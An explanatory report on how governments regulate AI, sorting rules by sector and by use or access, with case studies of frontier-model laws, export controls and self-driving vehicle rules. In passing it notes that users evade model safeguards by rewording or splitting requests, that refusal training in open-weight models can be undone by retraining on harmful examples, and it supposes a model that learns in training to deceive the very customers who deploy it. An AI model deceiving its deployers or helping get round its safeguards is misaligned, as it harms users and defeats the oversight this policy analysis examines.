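# Regulating AI by Sector and by Access: Industry Rules and Controls on Who Can Use Powerful Models

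## How AI models reach their users and how regulators act on them

Governments mostly regulate artificial intelligence either by writing rules for a particular industry that uses it, such as the makers of self-driving cars, or by limiting who may obtain the most powerful general-purpose models, for fear of what criminals and hostile states would do with them. Both approaches require a government to act on someone, such as a chip maker, a company that trains models, a hospital that buys a chatbot, or the person who uses it. Which of them it can regulate depends on how the technology passes from one to the next.

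An AI model is a computer program that has learned from examples how to turn inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer or a camera image into a steering command. Ordinary software instead follows rules that a programmer wrote. An AI system is a product or service that contains one or more models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, a model from the American company OpenAI, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access.

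### From chips to users

Claude, the American company Anthropic's model family, is a convenient example because Anthropic disclosed a good deal about its supply of computing power in the prospectus for its 2026 stock-market listing.

The AI supply chain starts with chips, because training and running a large model takes enormous numbers of specialised processors. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that it gets them mainly through the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with newer deals for Nvidia chips that belong to SpaceX. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, have invested in it and buy its products. Anthropic warned investors that these three companies might put their own computing needs first, or learn about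 its business from what it rents. These ties also matter to regulators, because a duty to monitor what customers do with rented chips would fall on companies that have their own commercial reasons to look.

The next stage is training, which the developer controls. The developer collects and cleans a huge body of text, images and other data, then runs it through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Whenever the model gets something wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. By the end, these strengths, called weights, hold what the model has learned. Developers then shape the model's behaviour with further training that rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. They also use this stage to make the model refuse dangerous requests.

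The *International AI Safety Report* put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). So a lot of the activity a regulator might care about happens before any customer uses the finished model, at a stage outsiders see little of.

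Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, but offers a hosted service in which customers send requests over the internet to a model running in a data centre and receive its answers. The customer may be a person using Anthropic's own app, or another company whose software sends requests through an API, which lets one program use another. Many customers buy access through cloud marketplaces, where cloud companies resell other firms' software online. These marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

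Regulators call the firm that makes a model or system its developer, and the firm that puts it to use its deployer. If a company uses Claude to power a customer-service chatbot, which a member of the public might ask for a refund, Anthropic is the developer and the company is the deployer. Anthropic is both when it runs its own app. Between the developer and the deployer there may be a firm that fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data) and another that builds it into a larger product. Because these roles easily overlap, the European Union's AI Act gives a deployer the duties of a provider, the Act's word for developer, if it substantially modifies a system or gives it a new purpose.

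Lawmakers differ on how much of the AI supply chain to regulate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that New York's and California's laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) put duties only on developers. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered auditors and operators of computing clusters.

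A system for a single task has a much shorter chain. The company that trains a driving system, for example, knows from the start that it will steer a car on public roads, and in a robotaxi service the same company may also choose the sensors, run the fleet and employ the people who monitor it remotely. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about software that screens job applicants and scores borrowers. Because the developer and deployer both know the system's purpose, they can foresee most of the ways it could hurt someone and test for them. An evaluator can state what the system is supposed to do, limit the test to the inputs it will meet, and expect the same result when a colleague repeats the test.

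Driving fits this description less well than credit scoring does, because streets produce situations that nobody put on the list. Evaluators can still check whether a car stopped for a pedestrian, but they have no comparable check for a model that writes both children's stories and legal briefs. They rely instead on tests of general abilities such as reasoning, and Wang and colleagues argue that scores on those tests are often only loosely related to how the model performs in a particular job.

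### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer can keep an AI model entirely to itself, offer it through an app, open an API, let customers fine-tune it on the developer's servers, or post the weights online for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, while Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because the developer holds back the training data and code.

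The developer of a hosted model keeps control over its use. It can log and filter requests, close an account, fix a flaw for every user at once, or switch the model off. Late on 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled all access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The US Commerce Department had barred it that day from giving any foreign national access to them. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying, which suggests that it had no quick way to sort its users by nationality. The department lifted the limits on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Users were to start regaining access on 1 July, according to *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and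 Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026).

No government could withdraw a model whose weights are already on thousands of hard drives. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an analysis of open-weight releases, describes the problem as "no undo button". Sites that host downloads, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person will find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and it cannot see the requests people make on their own machines. A user who has the weights can also fairly easily undo the training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, by training it again on harmful examples.

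The same freedom makes open weights useful. A university that could never afford to train a large model can study how an existing one works. Developers can adapt a model to a language that commercial firms neglect, and a clinic can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability measured.

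Control over hosted models is incomplete. Users still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Thieves could also steal the weights and run, unmonitored, a more capable model than any they could download. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, there was no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

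### The regulator's tools

Most AI rules reuse tools that regulators already had for cars, medicines and weapons.

A standard says what a product must do. US safety standards, for example, have required a rear-view camera in new passenger cars since 2018. A permit is permission that a firm needs before it starts and that the authority can withdraw. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to companies that want to run driverless cars on public roads. An export licence is permission to send a sensitive item abroad or hand it to a foreigner. The June order to Anthropic required one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the company needed a licence before exporting or transferring the two models to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

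Once a product is in use, a regulator mostly needs information. An audit provides some of it by checking whether a firm does what the law or its own safety plan requires. Lawmakers disagree on whether the auditor must come from outside the firm. S.B. 315, which Illinois approved in 2026, requires outside evaluation for frontier developers. New York's legislators removed the same requirement from their bill after fierce opposition, and California only asks developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

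An incident report is a notice to the authorities that something has gone wrong, and it usually has a deadline. California's S.B. 53 generally gives a developer 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to CSIS, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets more finely graded deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to a person's health or property.

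In a recall, a maker takes back or repairs products it has already sold. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and repaired them with an over-the-air software update. This worked because Tesla knows where its cars are and can reach them, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot track or reach the copies people have downloaded.

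Liability, finally, makes a firm pay for harm it caused. Wang and colleagues describe how US product liability lets an injured person pursue every company in the chain of sale and leaves the court to divide the damages among them. General-purpose models are hard to fit into this system. Courts usually limit liability to harm that a firm could have foreseen, and nobody holds the inventor of the telephone responsible for crimes that people plan over the phone. Component makers are also liable for a finished product only if their component was defective, if integrating it made it defective, or if they were substantially involved in the integration. This rule depends on a court being able to distinguish the component from the finished product, which is often impossible after another firm has fine-tuned a model.

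Lawyers divide these tools into *ex ante* ones, which act before harm, and *ex post* ones, which act after it. Standards, permits and licences belong to the former group and liability to the latter. Recalls and incident reports sit awkwardly between, since they often need a first accident in order to prevent the second. (Liability has some effect in advance too, because a firm that expects to pay for harm takes more care.)

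Regulators who wait for harm before acting have the advantage of knowing what the harm is. This can be a reasonable approach with cars, where a crash injures a few people, investigators find the fault, and the whole fleet gets the repair. It is a bad approach if the first accident is an epidemic. Wang and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of rules aimed at models themselves, accept that remedies after the fact may be inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible damage.

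Acting early is difficult because someone has to predict the harm. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable "critical harm". Wang and colleagues object that this depends on what users and deployers later do with the model. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may be ineffective or harmful, but the damage may already have happened by the time there is enough evidence to act.

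### Accident and misuse

In an AI accident, the system fails its own user. A driving system that doesn't detect a cyclist, for example, fails its passenger as well as the cyclist. Misuse is different because the system works well for a harmful user, such as a fraudster who clones an executive's voice and talks an employee into transferring millions. The *International AI Safety Report* makes the same distinction, but calls accidents "malfunctions" and adds a category for broad social effects such as lost jobs.

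The distinction matters because the remedies differ and can conflict. Better engineering reduces accidents, but it also makes a tool more useful to fraudsters. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same ability can help a company repair its code or help an attacker break into it.

Regulators also get less help from users in detecting misuse than in detecting accidents. A passenger wants the car to work and will report it when it doesn't, whereas someone who misuses a model hides the fact, lies about who they are, and moves to another model if the first one refuses. Regulators can therefore learn a fair amount about accidents, but rather little about misuse, from testing how a system behaves on a typical day. To assess misuse, they need to know the worst thing a patient adversary can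 extract. Accidents and misuse overlap when a user tricks a model into giving instructions it should have refused, because its safeguards have malfunctioned and the user has misused it.

Policy documents usually call harmful users "malicious actors" or "bad actors". America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025, warns of AI being "misused or stolen by malicious actors". The phrase covers criminals, terrorists and hostile states, and the evidence is uneven across these groups. It is solid for criminals, who already use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images. State-linked hackers use general-purpose models in their operations too, and states are also the most likely to steal model weights.

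There is much less evidence about terrorists. The worry is that a model could give a small group expertise it lacks, above all in biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Nobody knows how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing laboratory work would still hold novices back.

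These groups have very different resources. An identity check might stop a swindler with a stolen credit card, but a government with its own data centres and intelligence service can train a model, steal one, or rent access through a front company. Since none of them reveal who they are, a rule has to rely on some observable sign. The June 2026 order relied on nationality, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. It also caused every other customer to lose access for nearly three weeks.

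## Two ways to sort AI rules: by sector and by use or access

AI rules differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first, the sector axis, is how far a rule is limited to a single industry. At one end, a rule applies only to AI in one industry, such as cars or banking, and at the other, a general rule applies wherever anyone uses the technology. The second, the use-access axis, is what the rule controls. A use rule governs what people may do with an AI system and how they must do it, while an access rule governs who may obtain or run a model, its weights or the chips it needs.

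The sector axis sorts rules by the industry in which people use the AI, regardless of the regulated company's own industry. AI development and chip making are also industries, so if the company's industry counted, nearly every rule about powerful models would be sector-specific.

Because the familiar examples are car standards on one side and export controls on the other, the two axes can look like one. But a rule's position on one axis does not fix its position on the other:

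| | Use rule | Access rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Sector-specific** | A safety standard for self-driving cars | A model capable of hacking, reserved for firms that run critical infrastructure |
| **General** | A ban on social scoring in any industry | An export licence for a model |

A vehicle standard sets how a car must perform, and anyone may buy a car that meets it. An export licence instead controls who may receive a product. The June 2026 order against Anthropic covered foreign nationals regardless of their industry or intended use of the models.

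Social scoring means rating people over time on their behaviour or personal traits. The EU's AI Act bans it where the score leads to unfair treatment, and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The ban is a use rule because it depends on the system's purpose, so a company may supply the same model to the same customer for something else. It partly resembles an access rule because nobody may sell a system for the banned purpose. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* quotes the wording, which covers "placing on the market" and "putting into service" as well as use.

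Rules that both apply to one sector and control access are the hardest to find. The nearest case is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House issued in June 2026. It concerns "covered frontier models", meaning those whose hacking abilities pass a threshold on a classified test. The order directs officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including these models where appropriate. It also calls for a voluntary scheme in which developers and the government together choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order is weaker than the entry in the table because it does not require developers to keep anyone else out. Critical infrastructure also spans several industries, so the order belongs in the middle of the sector axis.

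This grid is an aid to analysis, and no statute uses it. It works better on single provisions than on whole laws, which often mix several kinds of rule.

### Placing a rule

A rule is usually easier to classify if you know whom it binds, what triggers it, what counts as compliance, and whether it applies to someone who never sells a product.

Whether a rule is sector-specific depends mostly on what triggers it. Some rules are triggered by an event peculiar to one industry, such as putting a car on the market, and others by something that could happen in any industry. Whether a rule governs use or access depends mostly on how a company complies with it. The rule governs use if the company must change how the system works or how its staff operate it, and access if the company must check a recipient, turn one away or get permission to supply one.

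A rule often binds someone other than the person the government is worried about. An export licence binds an American company in order to stop a foreign buyer over whom American courts have little power. Whether a rule reaches people who sell nothing does not affect its place in the grid, but it does show who escapes. A product standard usually misses the fraudster who runs a downloaded model at home, whereas a ban on a practice covers anyone who engages in it.

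Some common rules are harder to classify. A duty to audit hiring software, for example, binds the employer, which need not be a software company. It is a use rule because it applies when the employer uses the software to choose staff, and an audit satisfies it. Its place on the sector axis is less clear because every industry hires people. Lawyers generally treat employment as a field with its own law, which puts the duty towards the sector-specific end, though not as far along as a rule for cars.

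Broad drafting can make such a rule much more general. Texas' HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, covered AI systems that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, banking, insurance, health care, education or transport. Developers, distributors and all but small business users would have had to write risk plans and impact assessments. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that the bill's definition of a decision included the small choices that lead up to a larger one. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

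A company that runs a chatbot complies with an age limit by checking ages and turning children away, so the limit is an access rule by this test. Unlike an export licence, it is meant to protect the people it excludes. If the law instead let children in but required the chatbot to avoid sexual conversation with them, the company would comply by changing the product's behaviour, and the rule would govern use. A single statute could do both. Neither rule would cover a teenager who runs an open-weight model on a home computer.

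A licence for exporting AI chips is a general access rule, even though it applies to chip makers and their distributors. The seller must get permission for a particular buyer or destination, and the chips could be used to train a model for any industry. The rule is indirect because it covers hardware that the buyer might never use to train anything dangerous.

A duty to publish a safety plan doesn't fit on the use-access axis, because it neither limits access to a model nor forbids any use of it. It typically applies once a developer trains a model above a certain size, and it requires the developer to publish a document on how it will test for dangers and reduce them. The plan may lead to access limits, for example if the developer promises to guard the model's weights, but the duty itself is about how a company makes and looks after a model. Much recent law on frontier models is of this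 kind, including duties to report incidents. If training triggers the duty, even a company that sells nothing, such as one that builds a model only to trade on its own account, has to publish a plan.

### Horizontal, vertical and other labels

Lawyers call a law horizontal if it applies across industries and vertical if it applies within one. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of five national and regional frameworks, classes the EU's approach as mainly horizontal and the American one as mainly vertical. American agencies have tended to apply existing laws to AI. For instance, the Federal Trade Commission has explained how the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a company uses AI to refuse someone credit, housing or a job. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute in August 2026, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).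 No country is purely horizontal or vertical. In Europe, for example, a medical device that contains AI has to satisfy both the rules for medical devices and the AI Act.

"Vertical" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023) uses it for Chinese rules that each cover one technical capability, such as recommendation algorithms or generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. A rule for all generative AI is vertical in this sense, but it isn't specific to one sector, because hospitals and film studios both have to follow it.

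*Comparing Apples to Oranges* also separates rules that focus on a technology from rules that focus on an application. This distinction is similar to the use-access axis, but not identical. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing. That rule focused on a technology, but it didn't restrict access or govern use. Wang and colleagues also distinguish technology-neutral rules, which govern activities and their consequences, from technology-specific rules, which govern a particular technical method. A law against discriminatory hiring is neutral and a law on hiring algorithms is specific, but both are use rules. Wang and colleagues generally prefer neutral rules, partly because a company can escape a rule about one method by switching to another that does the same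 harm.

### Rules triggered by the size of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan sort rules only by what triggers them, which can be a use, a property of a model, or a property of the company that makes it. They argue that the company is usually the best trigger for the most advanced systems, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their proposal covers only frontier AI, not systems built for one task.

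Their objection to model triggers starts from S.B. 1047, the vetoed California bill. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a later amendment limited it to models whose training computation cost at least $100 million. The bill used training computation as a proxy for danger, but that proxy became less reliable in 2024. OpenAI's o1 model showed that a system could do much better at mathematics and coding by using more computation after training to work through each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

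Training computation is also hard to count. Developers now use models to generate training data, and a legislature would have to decide whether to count the computing used to generate that data, as well as failed runs that the developer restarts. Each state could decide differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just under the threshold. If a law instead used the dangerous property itself as the trigger, a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for that property.

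Rules that apply at the point of use have a different weakness for frontier models: they can put a duty on someone who can't carry it out. If a model learns in training to deceive people, the customer who later deploys it has little chance of noticing and may be the one it deceives.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore offer sample wording for a trigger based on company spending. It would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect such a figure to need updating less often than a computing threshold, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do. The trigger would exclude start-ups but cover Anthropic, which spends several times that much a year on computing alone.

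Some people who favor regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare those companies with banks. A medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so American law regulates medicines product by product. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's own procedures fail, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. On this view a frontier developer is more like a bank, because its models need continuous monitoring and some of its risks don't come from any one model. A rule about models would not cover an employee who sabotages the safety systems, or a foreign government that steals a training method and uses it to build its own model.

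A company trigger also avoids the need to define what counts as a new model, which is awkward to do when developers constantly adjust and recombine old ones. The law could require the company to report regularly on any major new capabilities it has found, and to report before making any especially risky decision.

One objection is that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that the trick would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. I think this reply holds up reasonably well.

 

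The harder objection is that a spending threshold covers too little. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, no rule for billion-dollar companies will cover the people running them. Open-weight models trail the frontier by perhaps a year or less, so that could happen soon after a danger first appears. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer. They maintain that the largest developers would still need their own rules, and they suggest spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

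A company trigger settles only one part of the sorting test, because a legislature could attach almost any requirement to it, including a duty to publish safety plans, a duty to guard weights or a ban on serving certain customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the choice of requirements open, listing options that range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power stations face. They also describe a hybrid, in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law.

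### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

The fullest count of sector-specific and general AI rules covers places outside the two countries that build most frontier models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the European Union and 19 countries and territories, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They define a middle power as a place that has no frontier developer but is influential as a market or rule-maker.

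Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026, and accepted only original texts. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a sub-class such as generative AI, or if it addressed risks specific to these models, like help with making biological weapons. They then extracted every provision on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and their monitoring, or reporting serious incidents. Where a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. They used AI tools for part of the extraction, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

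This produced 101 documents containing 382 provisions. Twenty-five of the documents, containing 97 of the provisions, each covered a single sector, which is about a quarter of both totals. Financial services had the most provisions, with 21, followed by digital services with 17 and criminal law with 12. Half of the jurisdictions had no sector-specific document.

The share of sector-specific rules across all of AI is probably higher, because the count would normally exclude rules unrelated to general-purpose models, such as a safety standard for self-driving cars. The count is also a poor guide to access rules, because Schwab and colleagues left out the United States, China, and all rules on defence or national security, which include most export controls. They also chose the jurisdictions for variety and warn against generalising from them.

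Many of the 101 documents are guidance, strategies or unpassed bills, and only 85 of the 382 provisions are binding and in force. But sector-specific guidance can have more force than its legal status suggests. None of the five financial documents is a statute, but 15 of their 21 provisions are recommendations from a body with enforcement powers. For example, a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence.

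That force rarely extends to the companies that train the models. Only 25 of the 97 sector-specific provisions apply to providers. Four of these concern the evaluation of a general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. A financial supervisor can tell a bank how to use a model but has no such authority over the model's developer.

Schwab and colleagues also sorted 127 prohibitions by what they target. Ninety forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability (something a system can do, whether or not anyone does it) and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. Like a safety plan, a ban on a capability falls outside the use-access axis because it governs what a developer may build. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. In principle, a regulator can enforce a capability ban before release by testing the model, while it can enforce a use ban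 only after someone breaks it. But none of the 127 prohibitions specifies the level of capability that triggers it, so a tester would not know which results count as a breach.

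## Rules for self-driving vehicles

The rules for self-driving vehicles are the most developed sector-specific rules on AI use. They cover how the vehicle drives, who certifies it and who is responsible for a crash. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In the European Union, a public authority must approve the design first. Britain is building a system in which a named company takes legal responsibility for the driving.

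Most of these laws rely on a scale from SAE International, an engineers' association. A Level 0 car may warn the driver but doesn't drive. At Level 1 it controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver keeps watching the road, as with Tesla's Autopilot. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person behind the wheel may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over, because it can bring itself to a safe stop. It works only within limits set by its maker, such as one city or good weather. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere a person could, but nobody sells one.

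The levels describe how the human and the machine divide the work, not how well the car drives, so a Level 4 car can drive worse than a Level 2 car with an alert driver. For lawyers, the important step is from Level 2 to Level 3, where the machine becomes the driver for at least part of the journey. Engineers call the equipment at Level 3 and above an automated driving system.

### Self-certification in the United States

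An American carmaker needs no approval before it sells a new model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, and the maker tests its own vehicle and declares that it complies, which is called self-certification. NHTSA later buys some cars and checks them. If a vehicle violates a standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, the agency can order a recall, though makers usually start one first.

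Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, but do not yet cover how well software drives. A company can therefore add its driving software to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals and sell the car without showing the federal government that the software can drive.

The same standards do obstruct vehicles without human controls, even though the missing pedals may matter much less than the software. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had to ask for an exemption, which federal law limits to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA found the design as safe overall as a compliant one and granted the exemption on 30 July 2026, the first for a passenger vehicle without manual controls, according to *NHTSA signals flexible approach to AV regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson. Zoox may deploy up to 5,000 vehicles over two years and must keep reporting data.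 It must also publish maps of where the vehicles operate and keep all its remote operators in the United States, according to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2026).

This limit may soon matter less because NHTSA is rewriting the standards that assume a human driver and expects that individual exemptions may then be unnecessary. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) explains that Tesla is counting on these changes for its two-seat Cybercab, which also lacks a steering wheel and pedals.

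NHTSA has also started work on standards for the driving itself, and hopes to finish the first by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. This is hard partly because American law requires safety standards to be objective. A manufacturer must be able to run the test, get the same result the agency would, and know that it has passed. Such a test is fairly simple to write for braking distance, but nobody has yet written one for judging whether a cyclist is about to turn.

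In the meantime, NHTSA relies on crash reports. Its Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. A 2025 amendment reduced the reporting requirements, and in May 2026 the agency sought approval to continue collecting the reports for three years. The reports help investigators notice patterns, such as several cars failing in the same way. But the order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drove, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

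States decide who may operate on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The state's utilities commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. A company that meets every federal rule may therefore still be unable to run a service in San Francisco.

Congress has considered taking much of this power away from the states. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would require a maker to develop a safety case, a documented argument that its vehicle is safe enough. In return, states could not ban the sale of a vehicle whose maker had developed one, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which examined a draft. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety,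 a consumer group, objected that the draft allowed commercial deployment without even a minimal federal safety evaluation and required less crash reporting than NHTSA already did. His first objection is serious, because a safety case is a weak safeguard if nobody outside the company has to read it.

A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted no, although she still expected an eventual bipartisan law. A separate draft would raise the exemption limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. Rules for driverless lorries have advanced more easily. In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a large transport bill that includes the first federal framework for them. In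 June the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was uncertain whether the committees responsible for other vehicles would act before the term ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse.

### Type approval and the safety case

In the European Union, a maker must obtain type approval before it sells a new model. It submits the design to a national authority, an independent technical service tests it, and the authority issues a certificate that every other member state accepts. The authority then checks that the cars leaving the factory match the approved design. The EU extended this system to fully automated vehicles in 2022, at first only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. (The EU's AI Act leaves the regulation of vehicles almost entirely to these rules.)

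Type approval developed around tests with a clear pass mark, such as a crash into a barrier at a fixed speed. Driving has no such test, because no list of road situations is complete. European and UN regulators have therefore moved towards judging the manufacturer's argument that its vehicle is safe and the way it runs its business.

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that the car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from between parked vehicles if a good driver could have stopped. The maker divides this into smaller claims about seeing the pedestrian, predicting their movement and braking in time. The maker supports each claim with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and explains why the evidence is enough. An assessor then looks for gaps, such as a simulation that contained no children.

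The assessor also audits the maker's safety management system, the company's procedures for finding and handling risks. It might examine who can stop a software release, or how a report from the road reaches the engineers. The audit matters more for a robotaxi than for an ordinary car because the software keeps changing after approval, and the authority cannot repeat the whole assessment for every update.

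On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international rules for driverless systems on this model. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as centred on a safety case combined with a safety management system. Makers must also validate the driving system by simulation, track tests and real driving, and monitor it after release. The drafts relied more on these elements "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

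The forum adopted two versions because its members use different legal systems. One is a UN Regulation for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's certificates, including EU members, Japan and the United Kingdom. Governments have six months to object to it, so it could not have taken effect by early December 2026. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, written so that countries with self-certification can use it too. The United States and China belong to the agreement behind it, but each still has to decide whether to put the rules into national law. Doing so could be awkward for the United States, because a safety case depends on an assessor's judgement and American standards have to be objective.

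The advantage of pre-market review is that an outsider examines the maker's reasoning before the public is exposed to the car. But the maker writes the argument and produces most of the evidence, and an assessor may not know enough to challenge either. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, supports the rules but warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

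China also requires approval and combines it with local trials. In November 2023 four national ministries opened a pilot scheme in which a carmaker and a fleet operator apply together to run Level 3 or Level 4 vehicles in a particular city. The industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars in December 2025. One could drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Robotaxis operate under city permits, and Shenzhen and Beijing have their own laws on automated vehicles.

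Chinese regulators became stricter about driver assistance after a Xiaomi car crashed in March 2025 and killed three people. The industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their systems could do and to stop using customers to test unfinished software. It also tightened control over remote updates, which American carmakers can generally release without prior approval.

### A company that answers for the driving in Britain

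Unlike the other two designs, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a clear national rule on who is responsible for the driving. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the maker or the software developer. This company vouches for the vehicle when applying for authorisation and remains responsible for how it drives afterwards.

If an authorised car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, commits no offence. Instead, the regulator can investigate the company, order it to fix the fault, fine it, or suspend the authorisation. The user-in-charge must still insure the car, and becomes responsible for the driving again after a proper request to take over. If nobody on board is in charge, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Under an earlier law, an injured person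 can claim from the vehicle's insurer without first proving which part of the software was at fault, and the insurer can then claim against the company.

The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give the regulator false safety information or withhold what it should have disclosed. Managers can also be guilty.

Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Average crash figures include drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car could beat the average and still not meet this standard. The government consulted on ten draft safety principles between June and September 2026. The law firm CMS expects the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Until then, Britain has only a pilot programme, which began in May 2026, and no evidence of how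 well the full system works.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, describes a statistical problem that each of these systems has to deal with. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Deaths are so rare per mile that a fleet could drive a long distance without one by luck.

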